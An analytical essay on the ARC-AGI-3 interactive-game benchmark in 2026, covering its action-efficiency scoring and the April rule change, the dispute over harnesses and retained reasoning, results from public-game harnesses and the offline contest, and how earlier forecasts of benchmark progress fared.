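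The foundation also limited the number of actions, because testing a leading model could cost tens of thousands of dollars. At launch, it stopped a model on any level where the model had used five times as many actions as a person typically needs. Completing a level with that many actions would score only 4%, so the limit barely lowers a model's score on that level. But a model has to complete each level to reach the next, so being stopped on level 2 also rules out the later levels, which have most of the weight.

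### The scoring change in April

ARC Prize changed the scoring on 14 April, less than three weeks after the launch. The original baseline was the second-lowest number of actions among the people who had tried the level. The foundation found that this depended too much on luck. In at least one game, an early choice made without enough information could make the best possible count impossible to achieve. The new baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of people completed it.

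The maximum score for a level also rose, from 100% to 115%. Under the old limit, a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one could not get full marks for the game. Now especially efficient play on one level can make up for slightly inefficient play on another. The game score still can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that completes the first four of five levels can score at most 10/15.

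The April version of the technical paper gets this maximum wrong in one place. The text gives it as 115%, but the formula applies the limit before squaring:

$$\min\left(1.15,\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

This would allow a level to score 1.15², or about 132%. The current rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, say that a level can receive at most 1.15. Both *Workspace Optimization* (2026) and *VISTA* (2026) give the official scorer's formula as

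$$\min\left(1.15,\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Researchers' actual scores are consistent with this. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a run in which 62% of the completed levels earned the maximum score of 115%.

The difference would affect results. If an agent earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game, under the actual rules it can take about 20% more actions than the baseline on level 5 and still score 100% for the game. Under the paper's formula, it could take 68% more.

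ARC Prize reported that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. But it also released new versions of 15 of the 25 public games on the same day, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). *Workspace Optimization* warns against comparing public scores from before and after that date, since the agent, the games and the scoring may all have changed.

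### The launch scores

*ARC-AGI-3* gives slightly different results for the semi-private games in its March and April versions:

| Model | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The 0.26% in the launch announcement was GPT-5.4's score, which was not the highest. By April, Opus 4.6 had moved from third place to first, which shows that the ranking meant little.

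The new scoring rules can't fully explain the differences. The median person never needs fewer actions than the second-best, and a higher maximum can't reduce a score, so the new rules can't have lowered the score of a given run. Yet GPT-5.4's score fell, and rounding doesn't explain the drop, since 0.26% would round up to 0.3%. The foundation must have changed something else, such as the runs or the games.

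Models with scores this low were very far from playing like people, but they could still have completed some levels. Suppose every game had seven levels, and a model completed only the first level of each, using three times as many actions as the baseline. Each first level would score 1/9 and have 1/28 of the game's weight, so the model's total would be 0.4%, the same as Gemini's score in April. A model that completed the first level of only a few games, but did so efficiently, could get the same score.

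The comparison with "100%" for people was even less informative. A model had to finish levels efficiently to score well, whereas the human figure only required two people to finish each game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned at the time that people and machines were not on the same scale. The foundation could have made the comparison fair by calculating an average RHAE for the people it tested. *momom2's shortform*, by a pseudonymous critic, estimated from the paper's graphs that this average would be between 40% and 80%. Even the bottom of that range is 80 times the best model's score, so a fair comparison would still have shown a large gap at launch.

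### The ban on special software

ARC Prize at first excluded any harness made for the games from its official leaderboard. Every model received the same short prompt, which began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model had to reply with an action, and its whole reply carried over to the next turn, so it could leave notes for itself. ARC Prize provided no tools, but a company could run its own behind the model's public interface.

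The foundation wanted to measure the model's ability to adapt, not the developer's. As an extreme example, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's actions. A harness can also help in less obvious ways, such as by telling the model to test each button first or by choosing its tools. People in the San Francisco tests had no such advice. ARC Prize put results from custom systems on a separate community leaderboard, where it normally doesn't check the scores.

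It had some evidence that these systems were fragile. Before the launch, researchers built harnesses with access to only three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33). A Duke University team let the model write Python code to search and process the record of its earlier moves. This addressed a serious problem, because each screen has 4,096 cells and a model soon runs out of room for old screens. The harness solved all three games with about as many actions as people needed.

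ARC Prize then tried the harnesses on the other public games. On a version of tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On bp35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that a harness's success on games its developers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones.

The result for tr87 points the other way, because the Duke team hadn't had access to that game either. Its harness therefore carried over almost perfectly to at least one unseen game. bp35 may simply be harder, since half of the people who tried tr87 finished it, compared with one in seven for bp35. Results from two games are enough to conclude that the harness was unreliable, but not that it helped only on the games it was built for.

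ARC Prize also took tr87 as proof that models had no trouble perceiving the screen or using the interface, since Opus 4.6 could win with the right strategy. But the harness let the model analyse the screens with code, so it may have succeeded because it no longer had to read them directly. Researchers could have tested this by giving the model the same strategic advice without letting it run code.

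momom2 objected to the whole policy, comparing it to banning chain-of-thought reasoning on ARC-AGI-1. The technical paper accepts part of this argument. It notes that chain-of-thought began as an outside technique and that OpenAI later built it into o1, and it expects the best ideas from harnesses to end up inside commercial models in the same way. Under the policy, they would then count. That is a reasonable way to measure finished products, but it means a low score might reflect a missing memory system more than an inability to learn. A person playing ls20 remembers earlier screens without having to write them down. ARC Prize later began reporting a second set of results that use a provider's own memory features.

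### Objections to squaring

According to momom2, the score penalizes performance below human level so heavily that it is not very informative until a system nearly matches people. Giving later levels more weight has a similar effect. The launch results support this criticism, since all four models scored within half a percentage point of zero, and readers could not tell whether any of them had made useful progress.

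Squaring can also change which system ranks first. Suppose one agent completes all five levels of a game with twice as many actions as a person, and another matches the human baseline on levels 1 to 3 and then gets stuck. The first agent scores 25% and the second 40%. Without squaring, the first would lead by 50% to 40%. The second agent isn't obviously more intelligent, because the first worked out the rules of every level, including the hardest.

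Chollet's definition of intelligence supports penalizing a system for needing more experience, but it doesn't support squaring the penalty. His 2019 formula divides by priors plus experience, so doubling a system's experience can at most halve its score. Under RHAE, doubling the number of actions cuts the score to a quarter. The designers chose the square because it separates nearly human play more clearly from much less efficient play. That made RHAE a good measure for systems close to human level, but no leading model was close to that level in March 2026.

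momom2 also complained that the baseline is noisy, because people come close to the best possible play on some levels and not on others. Squaring makes this worse. If the people who happened to try a level were quick and set a baseline of 20 actions instead of 25, an agent that took 25 would score 64% instead of 100%. With only two to ten people finishing most public games, such differences are likely on individual levels, though many of them should cancel out over several hundred levels.

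## April to December 2026: from under 1% to human efficiency

Five weeks after the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the best models still scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 70.3% without that software.

### How the first models failed

ARC Prize looked for the causes of the low scores in 160 replays of games played by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and described its method in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (1 May 2026). GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%, both with the official harness, which the foundation now calls the Standard harness. The staff wrote down a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in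 the official test, so the staff ran it again in a mode that asked it to describe its thinking.

Most often, a model learned what a key did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player must turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target in the top left corner. By its fourth move, Opus 4.7 knew which key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. It never combined the two actions into a plan and scored zero.

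Models also mistook the games for well-known video games because of vague resemblances, although the designers had avoided real-world imagery. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, where the player matches a symbol to a target, for Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks. In other games, models mentioned Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply.

In the third kind of failure, a model passed a level without understanding the game and then got stuck on the next one. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. That level could be passed despite the mistake, but the second required pushing objects and matching shapes. Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them and never recovered. ARC Prize concluded that passing an early level is a noisy sign of understanding.

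The two models also failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled on a theory quickly and kept to it, whether or not it was right. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities but seldom committed to one. Both noticed that movements are mirrored in ar25. Opus used this to clear the first level, while GPT-5.5 went back to considering whether the game was Tetris or Tower of Hanoi.

Memory loss may partly explain these failures, which ARC Prize treated as failures of reasoning. OpenAI found in July that the official harness deleted its models' private reasoning after every move. A model would then have to decide again each time what game it was playing, which is roughly how GPT-5.5 behaved.

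### The climb on the hidden games

Claude Opus 4.8 raised the record to 1.5%. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, playing the 55 semi-private games cost more than the foundation's $10,000 limit. ARC Prize also reworded its prompt to invite models to pass information forward with each action, so later scores are not strictly comparable with those of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

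The next three records came within two months:

| Date | Model and reasoning setting | Harness | Score on semi-private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | Standard | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5, high | Standard | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Standard | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, high | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had beaten. ARC Prize had little time before the release, so it tested the model only at the high setting. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize credited the result to stronger logical reasoning, and saw the model translate games into algebraic notation and write its own equations for reflections.

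In the Standard harness, the score rose from 0.43% to 62.7% in about four months. Even allowing for the new prompt, most of that increase must have come from the models. The last row of the table also reflects a change of harness, which by itself raised Astra's score by 37 points.

### What a model lost between moves

A reasoning model produces two kinds of text. It first writes private reasoning, which its developer usually hides, and then a visible reply. In ARC-AGI-3 the reply contains the next action and any notes the model wants to leave for itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, describes what the official harness did with this text:

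1. After each action, it discarded the private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans and insights behind them.
2. Once the conversation was longer than 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest messages. The model then lost its early moves, the screens they had produced and the notes that went with them.

A screen has 4,096 cells. At one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold at most about 42 screens. Opus 4.7 took 37 actions on the first level of ka59, so a model could run out of room soon after that level, when it needed to remember what it had learned there. It could avoid this by copying its important notes into each new reply, but it had to know in advance which ones would matter.

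OpenAI used two settings that are also active in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the private reasoning in the conversation, so a model that has planned five moves doesn't have to work out the plan again after the first. Compaction replaces an overlong conversation with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. Here is what a model would have on its 60th move if about 40 screens fit:

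| Information | Official harness | OpenAI's two settings |
|---|---|---|
| Recent screens | About the last 40 | Those since the last summary |
| Earlier moves | Nothing, unless the model copied its notes forward | A summary |
| Private reasoning | Nothing | Kept, or included in the summary |

With both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. It spent less time reasoning before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

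OpenAI ran the test itself and gave no separate scores for the two settings, so we can't tell which one helped more. The right comparison is with 13.3%, since Sol's official 7.8% came from the semi-private games. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%, so Sol still played worse than the average tester.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons between models fair. The Decoder identified the main dispute as whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface had. If so, the shared approach was not neutral. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so removing it put them in a situation they had not been trained for.

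### Two harnesses for the same model

By the time ARC Prize published Astra's results in September, it had decided to report scores with both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the minimal interface the foundation had used since the launch. The Provider Adapter uses whatever features the provider offers to keep a model's reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

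ARC Prize ran Astra at six reasoning settings in each:

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
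| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter, the reasoning setting made almost no difference. Scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, a gap equivalent to less than two games out of 55. In the Standard harness, more reasoning generally helped a lot. The most thorough setting was also the cheapest, probably because a model that doesn't understand a game keeps making moves, and each move costs money.

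Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as it did at the low setting. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but the harness's design may be the reason. A model with no private reasoning may think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At the low setting, the same thoughts would be private and disappear after the move. Comparing the notes from the two runs would show whether this is right.

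After Astra's release, many reports compared its score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the scores came from different tests, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. The article also notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning.

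The headline still goes too far. The harness accounts for much of the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%, but a weaker model with similar help did not come close to solving the benchmark. In OpenAI's own test, Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction, yet it scored only 38.3% on the public games. Astra scored at least 96.7% on the hidden games with the same kind of help.

ARC Prize says it keeps the Standard harness because it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. The foundation also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it, since it supplies all the information needed. The adapter is used to measure how well a model plays with the memory features its provider designed for it. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Across all its runs, it was also about 3.7 times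 as fast with the adapter.

The adapter is the fairer choice for comparing a model with people, who remember earlier moves and their reasons for making them. Under the Standard harness, a model loses its reasoning after every move and keeps only its notes. Writing good notes under those conditions is a skill, but ARC Prize never tested people on it. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because each provider's memory features are different and outsiders can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's software keeps. Even in those comparisons, a higher score could mean better note-taking rather than faster learning.

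### The December standings

The choice of harness affects which model comes first. Faisal gives these scores from ARC Prize's December announcement:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's list of results has one score per model and doesn't name the harness. It gives 97.7% for Fable 5.2, which presumably comes from the adapter, since the model scored 81.2% in the Standard harness. If so, the adapter raised Fable's score by about 16 points, GPT-6.2 Astra's by 30 and Argon's by 48. That narrowed the range of their scores from 31 points to 3 or less, so the adapter scores now hardly distinguish the three models.

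The same list, again without naming the harness, shows that most other developers were still far behind in the autumn:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 61.4% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small were two points apart on the grid puzzles and 70 points apart on the games. Different harnesses might account for part of the gap on the games, but two better settings only tripled Sol's score, and tripling Inkling's would bring it to about 8%. Skill at ARC-AGI-2 therefore did not automatically carry over to the games. The scores don't show whether this is because the games require something the puzzles do not, as their designers intended, or because some of the puzzle scores owed a lot to practice.

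### Perfect scores on the public games

Outside developers had come close to 100% on the public games in July, before any model had passed 31% on the hidden ones. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema, which makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan.

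The model first decides which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a function that takes a screen and an action and predicts the next screen. Suppose that pressing a key has moved the player's piece one column to the right eight times in a row, and on the ninth press the piece stays where it is:

```
                   after press 8    after press 9
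program predicts   column 9         column 10
game shows         column 9         column 9
```

The program is wrong about the ninth press. The model notices a grey cell in column 10, adds a rule that grey cells block movement, and runs the new program on all nine recorded moves. If the program now predicts every screen correctly, the model can use it to search for a route to the goal, trying every single move, then every sequence of two, and so on. The score is based on the number of actions, and these trial moves don't count because they don't happen in the real game. But even a program that correctly predicts everything seen so far may be wrong about an object the player hasn't touched yet.

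Schema scored 98.98% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. For the first score, Zeng and colleagues played every game with Opus 4.8, then used Fable 5 to replay any that scored below 80. For the second, they played every game with Sol at a lower setting, then used its maximum setting to replay any that scored below 80. They kept the better result for each replayed game.

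NVIDIA (2026) reported a score of 100.00% in August for Agentic Variation Operators (AVO), its harness for long tasks, using Claude Opus 5. AVO finished all 183 levels with 12% fewer actions than the VISTA system. NVIDIA had built AVO to speed up code for graphics processors. A main agent plans, makes changes, tests them and stores what it learns in a lasting memory, while a supervisor steps in when progress stalls. For the games, NVIDIA changed only the tools and how the agent gets its results, so AVO is better evidence for a general method than a harness written for ARC.

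NVIDIA described this as raising Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but the 30% comes from the semi-private games and the 100% from the public ones. In the official harness, Sol scored nearly twice as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones, so Opus 5 probably started above 30% on the public games.

Several other systems did about as well. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one called baseline1 at 99.0% for $400, Retrodict at 99.9% for $654 and Tycho at 100.0% for $2,986, all dated between 15 and 29 July. Retrodict must show that a proposed rule reproduces the recorded history before it can make real moves based on that rule. In May, a team of six agents that also wrote programs to model the game rules had scored 38.1% for $18,000.

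These scores deserve less weight than the verified ones. Developers reported them, and ARC Prize does not normally check them. Anyone can play the 25 public games, so a developer can tune a harness to them even without hard-coding any solutions. Newer models may also have trained on replays posted online. And the public games seem easier for models, since Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the non-public games.

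Astra's adapter run in September addressed part of this doubt. It reached 99.9% on games the public couldn't see, in a harness that gave it no advice about games and no tools for running code. This makes the earlier scores less surprising, though it doesn't verify them. It also shows that a strong model can solve the games without ARC Prize supplying a harness that builds and tests programs.

### Fewer actions than people

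ARC Prize found that Astra, run in the adapter at maximum reasoning, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected AI to need many more actions than people. It observed that once a leading model understands how a game works, the model generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

The score doesn't show how large this lead is, because each level is capped at 115%. A player reaches that cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and a model that used half as many actions as the baseline would score no higher.

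Because the baseline is a median, Astra beat typical successful players, not necessarily the best ones. Astra also had an advantage because the score doesn't include reasoning time. People had about 20 minutes per game, and when they were in a hurry, trying a key could be quicker than working out what it would do. Astra could reason for as long as its setting allowed without adding to its move count. It learned from fewer moves than people did, which is what Chollet had asked for, but it may have replaced some of those moves with computation.

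In the replays, Astra kept track of the games in a shorthand it made up as it played. On one level of s5i5, where the player changes the length of coloured parts, its notes included the three-step plan `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` for the parts with colours 8 and 10. In wa30, it recorded the turn, its position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it faced, all on one line. Such notes take up far less room than a screen of 4,096 cells. Like Schema's programs, they record the state of the game and what each action will change, but nothing checks them automatically against the history.

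ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but thought Astra's were unusually precise and dense. When it gave Astra a separate harness that could run code, the model wrote its own software for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one to compare its predictions with the screen. ARC Prize cautioned that these results reflect the model and its tools together, because the people it tested could not run code.

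Astra was still much more expensive than people. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. At about nine games per session, ARC Prize's testers cost $12.78 per game, plus a $5 bonus for each game they finished. Before bonuses, Astra cost about 27 times as much per attempted game. But people finished only about 42% of the public games they tried. If they did equally well on the hidden games, each finished game cost about $35 including the bonus, and Astra cost about ten times as much.

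The foundation also priced only the energy that a tester's brain uses, which is 0.067 cents per game at 20 watts and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. It called this a closer proxy for comparison with AI, but it is not like-for-like either, because Astra's price covers hardware, staff and profit as well as electricity. OpenAI has not said how much electricity the run used.

### The offline competition

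Entrants to the ARC-AGI-3 track on Kaggle could not use Astra or any other commercial model. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, the winner on ARC-AGI-2, came second. According to Faisal, nobody claimed the track's $700,000 grand prize.

Tufa Labs had also won the track's first milestone prize, for the best open-source entry by 30 June. ARC Prize describes that version, The Duck, as using a small open model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6, to play by writing and running Python. The model can view the screen as a picture or as text, or zoom in on a region. When its memory fills, the software deletes the oldest messages, as the official harness does. The team found that its hand-designed tools made the model play worse, and that the gains came from image input and better base models.

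The next two entries in June used Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, to look at the board and choose actions without writing code. The third-placed entrant, Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, built a system that could propose several actions and pick the best, but it scored highest with those features switched off. He also found that results on the public games predicted leaderboard scores poorly, which is another reason to be cautious about the perfect public scores.

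By the end of the contest, a stronger open model was available. The system Frieder describes reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours on one graphics processor. Its agents saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files so they would still have them when older messages dropped out of the conversation.

The winning score of 72.56% is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the Standard harness, but the two are hard to compare. Tufa Labs designed its software for these games, which isn't allowed in the Standard harness, and the competition's final results come from private games. The winning score also exceeds OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester, although that estimate is for the public games.

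### The winning paper: keep everything and search it

The competition's paper track received 708 submissions, up from 90 in 2024. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place. They are the Duke University team whose earlier harness ARC Prize had tested on tr87. Their approach keeps a complete record of a game and lets the model search it with code.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that affects any system with limited memory. A system that saves only a summary, as in compaction, may lose a detail whose importance becomes clear 200 moves later, but one that saves everything may not be able to find that detail again. PRO-LONG saves everything and relies on the model's programming skill to search the record.

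After every action, the software adds an entry to a text file with the action's number, the level, the score, the model's plan, the action itself and the resulting screen. The model can search this file. For example, it can find out which moves completed a level by looking for every entry where the score changed. On the seventh level of s5i5, Fable 5 wrote a script that replayed all its recorded actions through its own simulation of the game and compared the predicted screens with the real ones, and it then corrected a rule it had got wrong. Schema requires its model to work this way, whereas PRO-LONG's instructions, which are only about 30 lines long, leave the choice to the model.

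Fox and colleagues compared PRO-LONG with the same coding agent without the log. The log raised the average score on the public games by 18 percentage points, with gains of 15.7 to 21.0 points across the three models they tried. With GPT-5.5, PRO-LONG scored 41.2%, below the best earlier harness's 45.1%, but it used 5.8 times fewer tokens. With Opus 4.6 it scored 42.4%, the best public result for that model. With Fable 5 it scored 97.4%, but this was the better of two runs and was allowed more actions than the others.

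The log helped most in games where the current screen does not show how the game works, which is where a memory of earlier moves should matter. Better search tools also raised scores steadily, while special note-taking tools added little. A model that can look up what happened has less need to guess what will be worth remembering than a model in the Standard harness, which can keep only its notes.

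The team also tested PRO-LONG on NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game where one attempt can take more than 10,000 actions. Models learn its rules in training, so the hard part is planning and learning from earlier defeats. The agent scored up to 2.2 times as high when it could search a log of its previous attempts as it did without one. Its best attempt scored 40.8% on a scale based on how often people who get that far go on to win, compared with 20.6% for the previous best published attempt.

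## How long each version lasted and what its designers expected

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 just over five months after the launch. ARC-AGI-1 had lasted five years and ARC-AGI-2 thirteen months, if a version's life ends when any system first scores 85%, the threshold for the main prize on the grid puzzles. Stricter conditions give longer lives:

| Version and launch | First score | Conditions | First score of 85% or more | Time since launch |
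|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, November 2019 | 20% (2020 contest) | Any cost | o3-preview, 20 December 2024 | 5 years 1 month |
| | | At most $10,000 a run | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 6 years 1 month |
| | | Offline contest | Never; best 55.5% | |
| ARC-AGI-2, 24 March 2025 | Below 5% | Any cost, or at most $10,000 | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | 13 months |
| | | Offline contest | Four teams, results of 4 December 2026 | 20 months |
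| ARC-AGI-3, 25 March 2026 | 0.37% (best model) | Custom harness, public games, unverified | Several systems, July 2026 | About 4 months |
| | | Provider Adapter | GPT-6 Astra, 2 September 2026 | 5 months |
| | | Standard harness | Not by December 2026; best 81.2% | Over 8 months |
| | | Offline contest | Not by December 2026; best 72.56% | Over 8 months |

The 85% threshold is also harder to reach on ARC-AGI-3, where the score depends on how many actions the agent takes. An agent that finished every level but took 10% more actions than the human baseline would score 83%.

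### What counts as beating the test

Cost made the biggest difference on ARC-AGI-1. Greenblatt had set up the question *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts. The question used roughly ARC Prize's $10,000 cost limit. o3-preview's cheaper run scored 82.8%, just short of 85%, and its 91.5% run cost far more than the limit, so the question resolved "no" for 1 January 2025, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement.

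Under that rule, Astra didn't beat ARC-AGI-3 in September either. Its cheapest run with the Provider Adapter cost $17,332, according to ARC Prize. In an interview at the launch, summarized in TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), Knoop had defended the $10,000 cap as a way to detect real progress instead of brute force. The foundation still listed Astra's results as records. Brute force is unlikely to explain them, since Astra scored high at every reasoning setting, but applying the cap to one record and not another makes it harder to compare how long each version lasted.

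Nobody beat ARC-AGI-1 in the offline contest, because the contest moved to ARC-AGI-2 after one year. ARC Prize had promised to keep the competition going until an efficient open-source system reached 85%, but it changed the puzzles before any did. A commenter on Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* thought the switch would be unfair to people who had worked hard on the old set, unless the rules had warned them. DeepSeek's downloadable model later scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at two cents per task, so an offline entry could probably pass it now if it could run on the contest's hardware.

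Models beat ARC-AGI-2 at less than human cost from the start. GPT-5.5 passed 85% at $1.87 per task, compared with the $17 that ARC Prize listed for a person. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline but cost far more per game than a human tester.

### Did the versions fall faster?

The lifetimes of 61, 13 and 5 months are weak evidence of a steady acceleration, because few people worked on ARC-AGI-1 for most of its life. In the June 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel said friends of his who were experienced machine-learning researchers had never heard of it. Chollet said benchmarks usually become popular when they are already fairly tractable, which ARC had not been.

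That changed with the million-dollar prize. By the end of 2024, ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had shifted their priorities to ARC, and had heard from several large corporate labs with internal projects. If ARC-AGI-1 is counted from the launch of the prize, the three versions lasted 6, 13 and 5 months, which shows no clear trend. Chollet said in the interview, however, that the big labs had also tried ARC in the early years and had published nothing because their results were bad.

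Patel gave a reason to expect any such test to fall suddenly. On a problem with many steps, a model may find the right approach long before it is reliable enough to finish. He described models progressing from solving a problem once in 1,000 attempts to once in 100, then once in 10, and soon nearly always.

On a hypothetical ten-step puzzle, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves the whole puzzle 0.6% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Gradual progress on the steps would therefore look like a long period of failure followed by a jump. When Patel asked why the same thing wouldn't happen with ARC, Chollet called it "an empirical question."

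The later versions took longer to build than models took to beat them. Chollet and colleagues had begun work on ARC-AGI-2 by 2022, more than two years before its launch. ARC Prize had started on the third version by December 2024, 15 months before its release. ARC Prize has to start work on each test well before it knows what models will be able to do when the test is released.

### What the designers forecast

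None of Chollet, Knoop and Kamradt appears to have published a date by which they expected ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3 to be beaten. ARC Prize wrote in December 2024 that it wanted to design "enduring" benchmarks, but did not say how long they should last. The founders' more specific forecasts were about particular prizes, models and abilities.

Knoop said in June 2024 that ARC would probably take years to solve. Six months later, o3 passed 85% on the puzzles, sooner than he predicted. But Knoop was describing the prize for offline, open-source systems, and his prediction held for that prize. Nobody met its target until December 2026, on a harder set of puzzles.

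Chollet's forecast of December 2024 held up better. He expected o3 to score perhaps under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even at high compute, while a smart person would still score over 95% without training. ARC Prize later estimated that o3-preview would score below 30% at either level of compute, though it never ran the high-compute version on the new puzzles. The human half of the forecast is also untested, because the published figures are averages and panel results rather than one strong solver's score on a whole set. The forecast was about o3, not about how soon a later model would succeed.

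The designers expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, and ARC Prize chose it as the measure of that gap. The expectation clearly failed for the leading models within six months of the launch, though ARC Prize says it still holds for brute-force methods.

Chollet also expected ARC-AGI-3 to be harder to beat with special software. In a 2026 interview with the startup investor Y Combinator, summarized in Summify's *François Chollet*, he argued that the hidden games differed enough from the public ones to resist the harnesses that had worked on ARC-AGI-2. He was partly right. Tufa Labs won the offline contest with software built for the games but reached only 72.56%. The Provider Adapter, which contains no advice about games, raised scores much further.

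### What outsiders forecast

Forecasters outside the foundation mostly expected slower progress than occurred, though many of the forecasts came from very few people. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), opened in July 2024, and its four forecasters had a median of July 2026. A second Metaculus question, *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024), opened that October. Its 12 forecasters had a median of August 2025 and put only a 25% chance on a date before mid-February 2025, but o3 passed 85% in December 2024.

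Traders on the prediction market Manifold at one point put the chance that the top ARC-AGI-2 score would reach 50% in 2025 at 6%. Poetiq's system scored 54% that December, although it was software built around a commercial model, and some questions of this kind exclude such systems.

The following spring, a trader bet against a score above 90% before April 2026. With 27 days left, the trader wrote on Manifold that the best single models were scoring 30–50% and that 90% would take a qualitative breakthrough. This reasoning was months out of date, and Gemini 3 Deep Think had already scored 84.6%. The bet was still sound, because no verified model had passed 85% by April.

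People forecasting the offline contest had mixed results. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, asked what score would win in 2025. Its final crowd forecast, made when the provisional standings were already visible, gave a 54% chance to a winning score between 20% and 30%, and NVARC won with 24%. For the 2026 contest, Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* stood at 46% in February. One trader there called the gap between 24% and the 85% target "enormous" and bet that nobody would close it, but four teams did.

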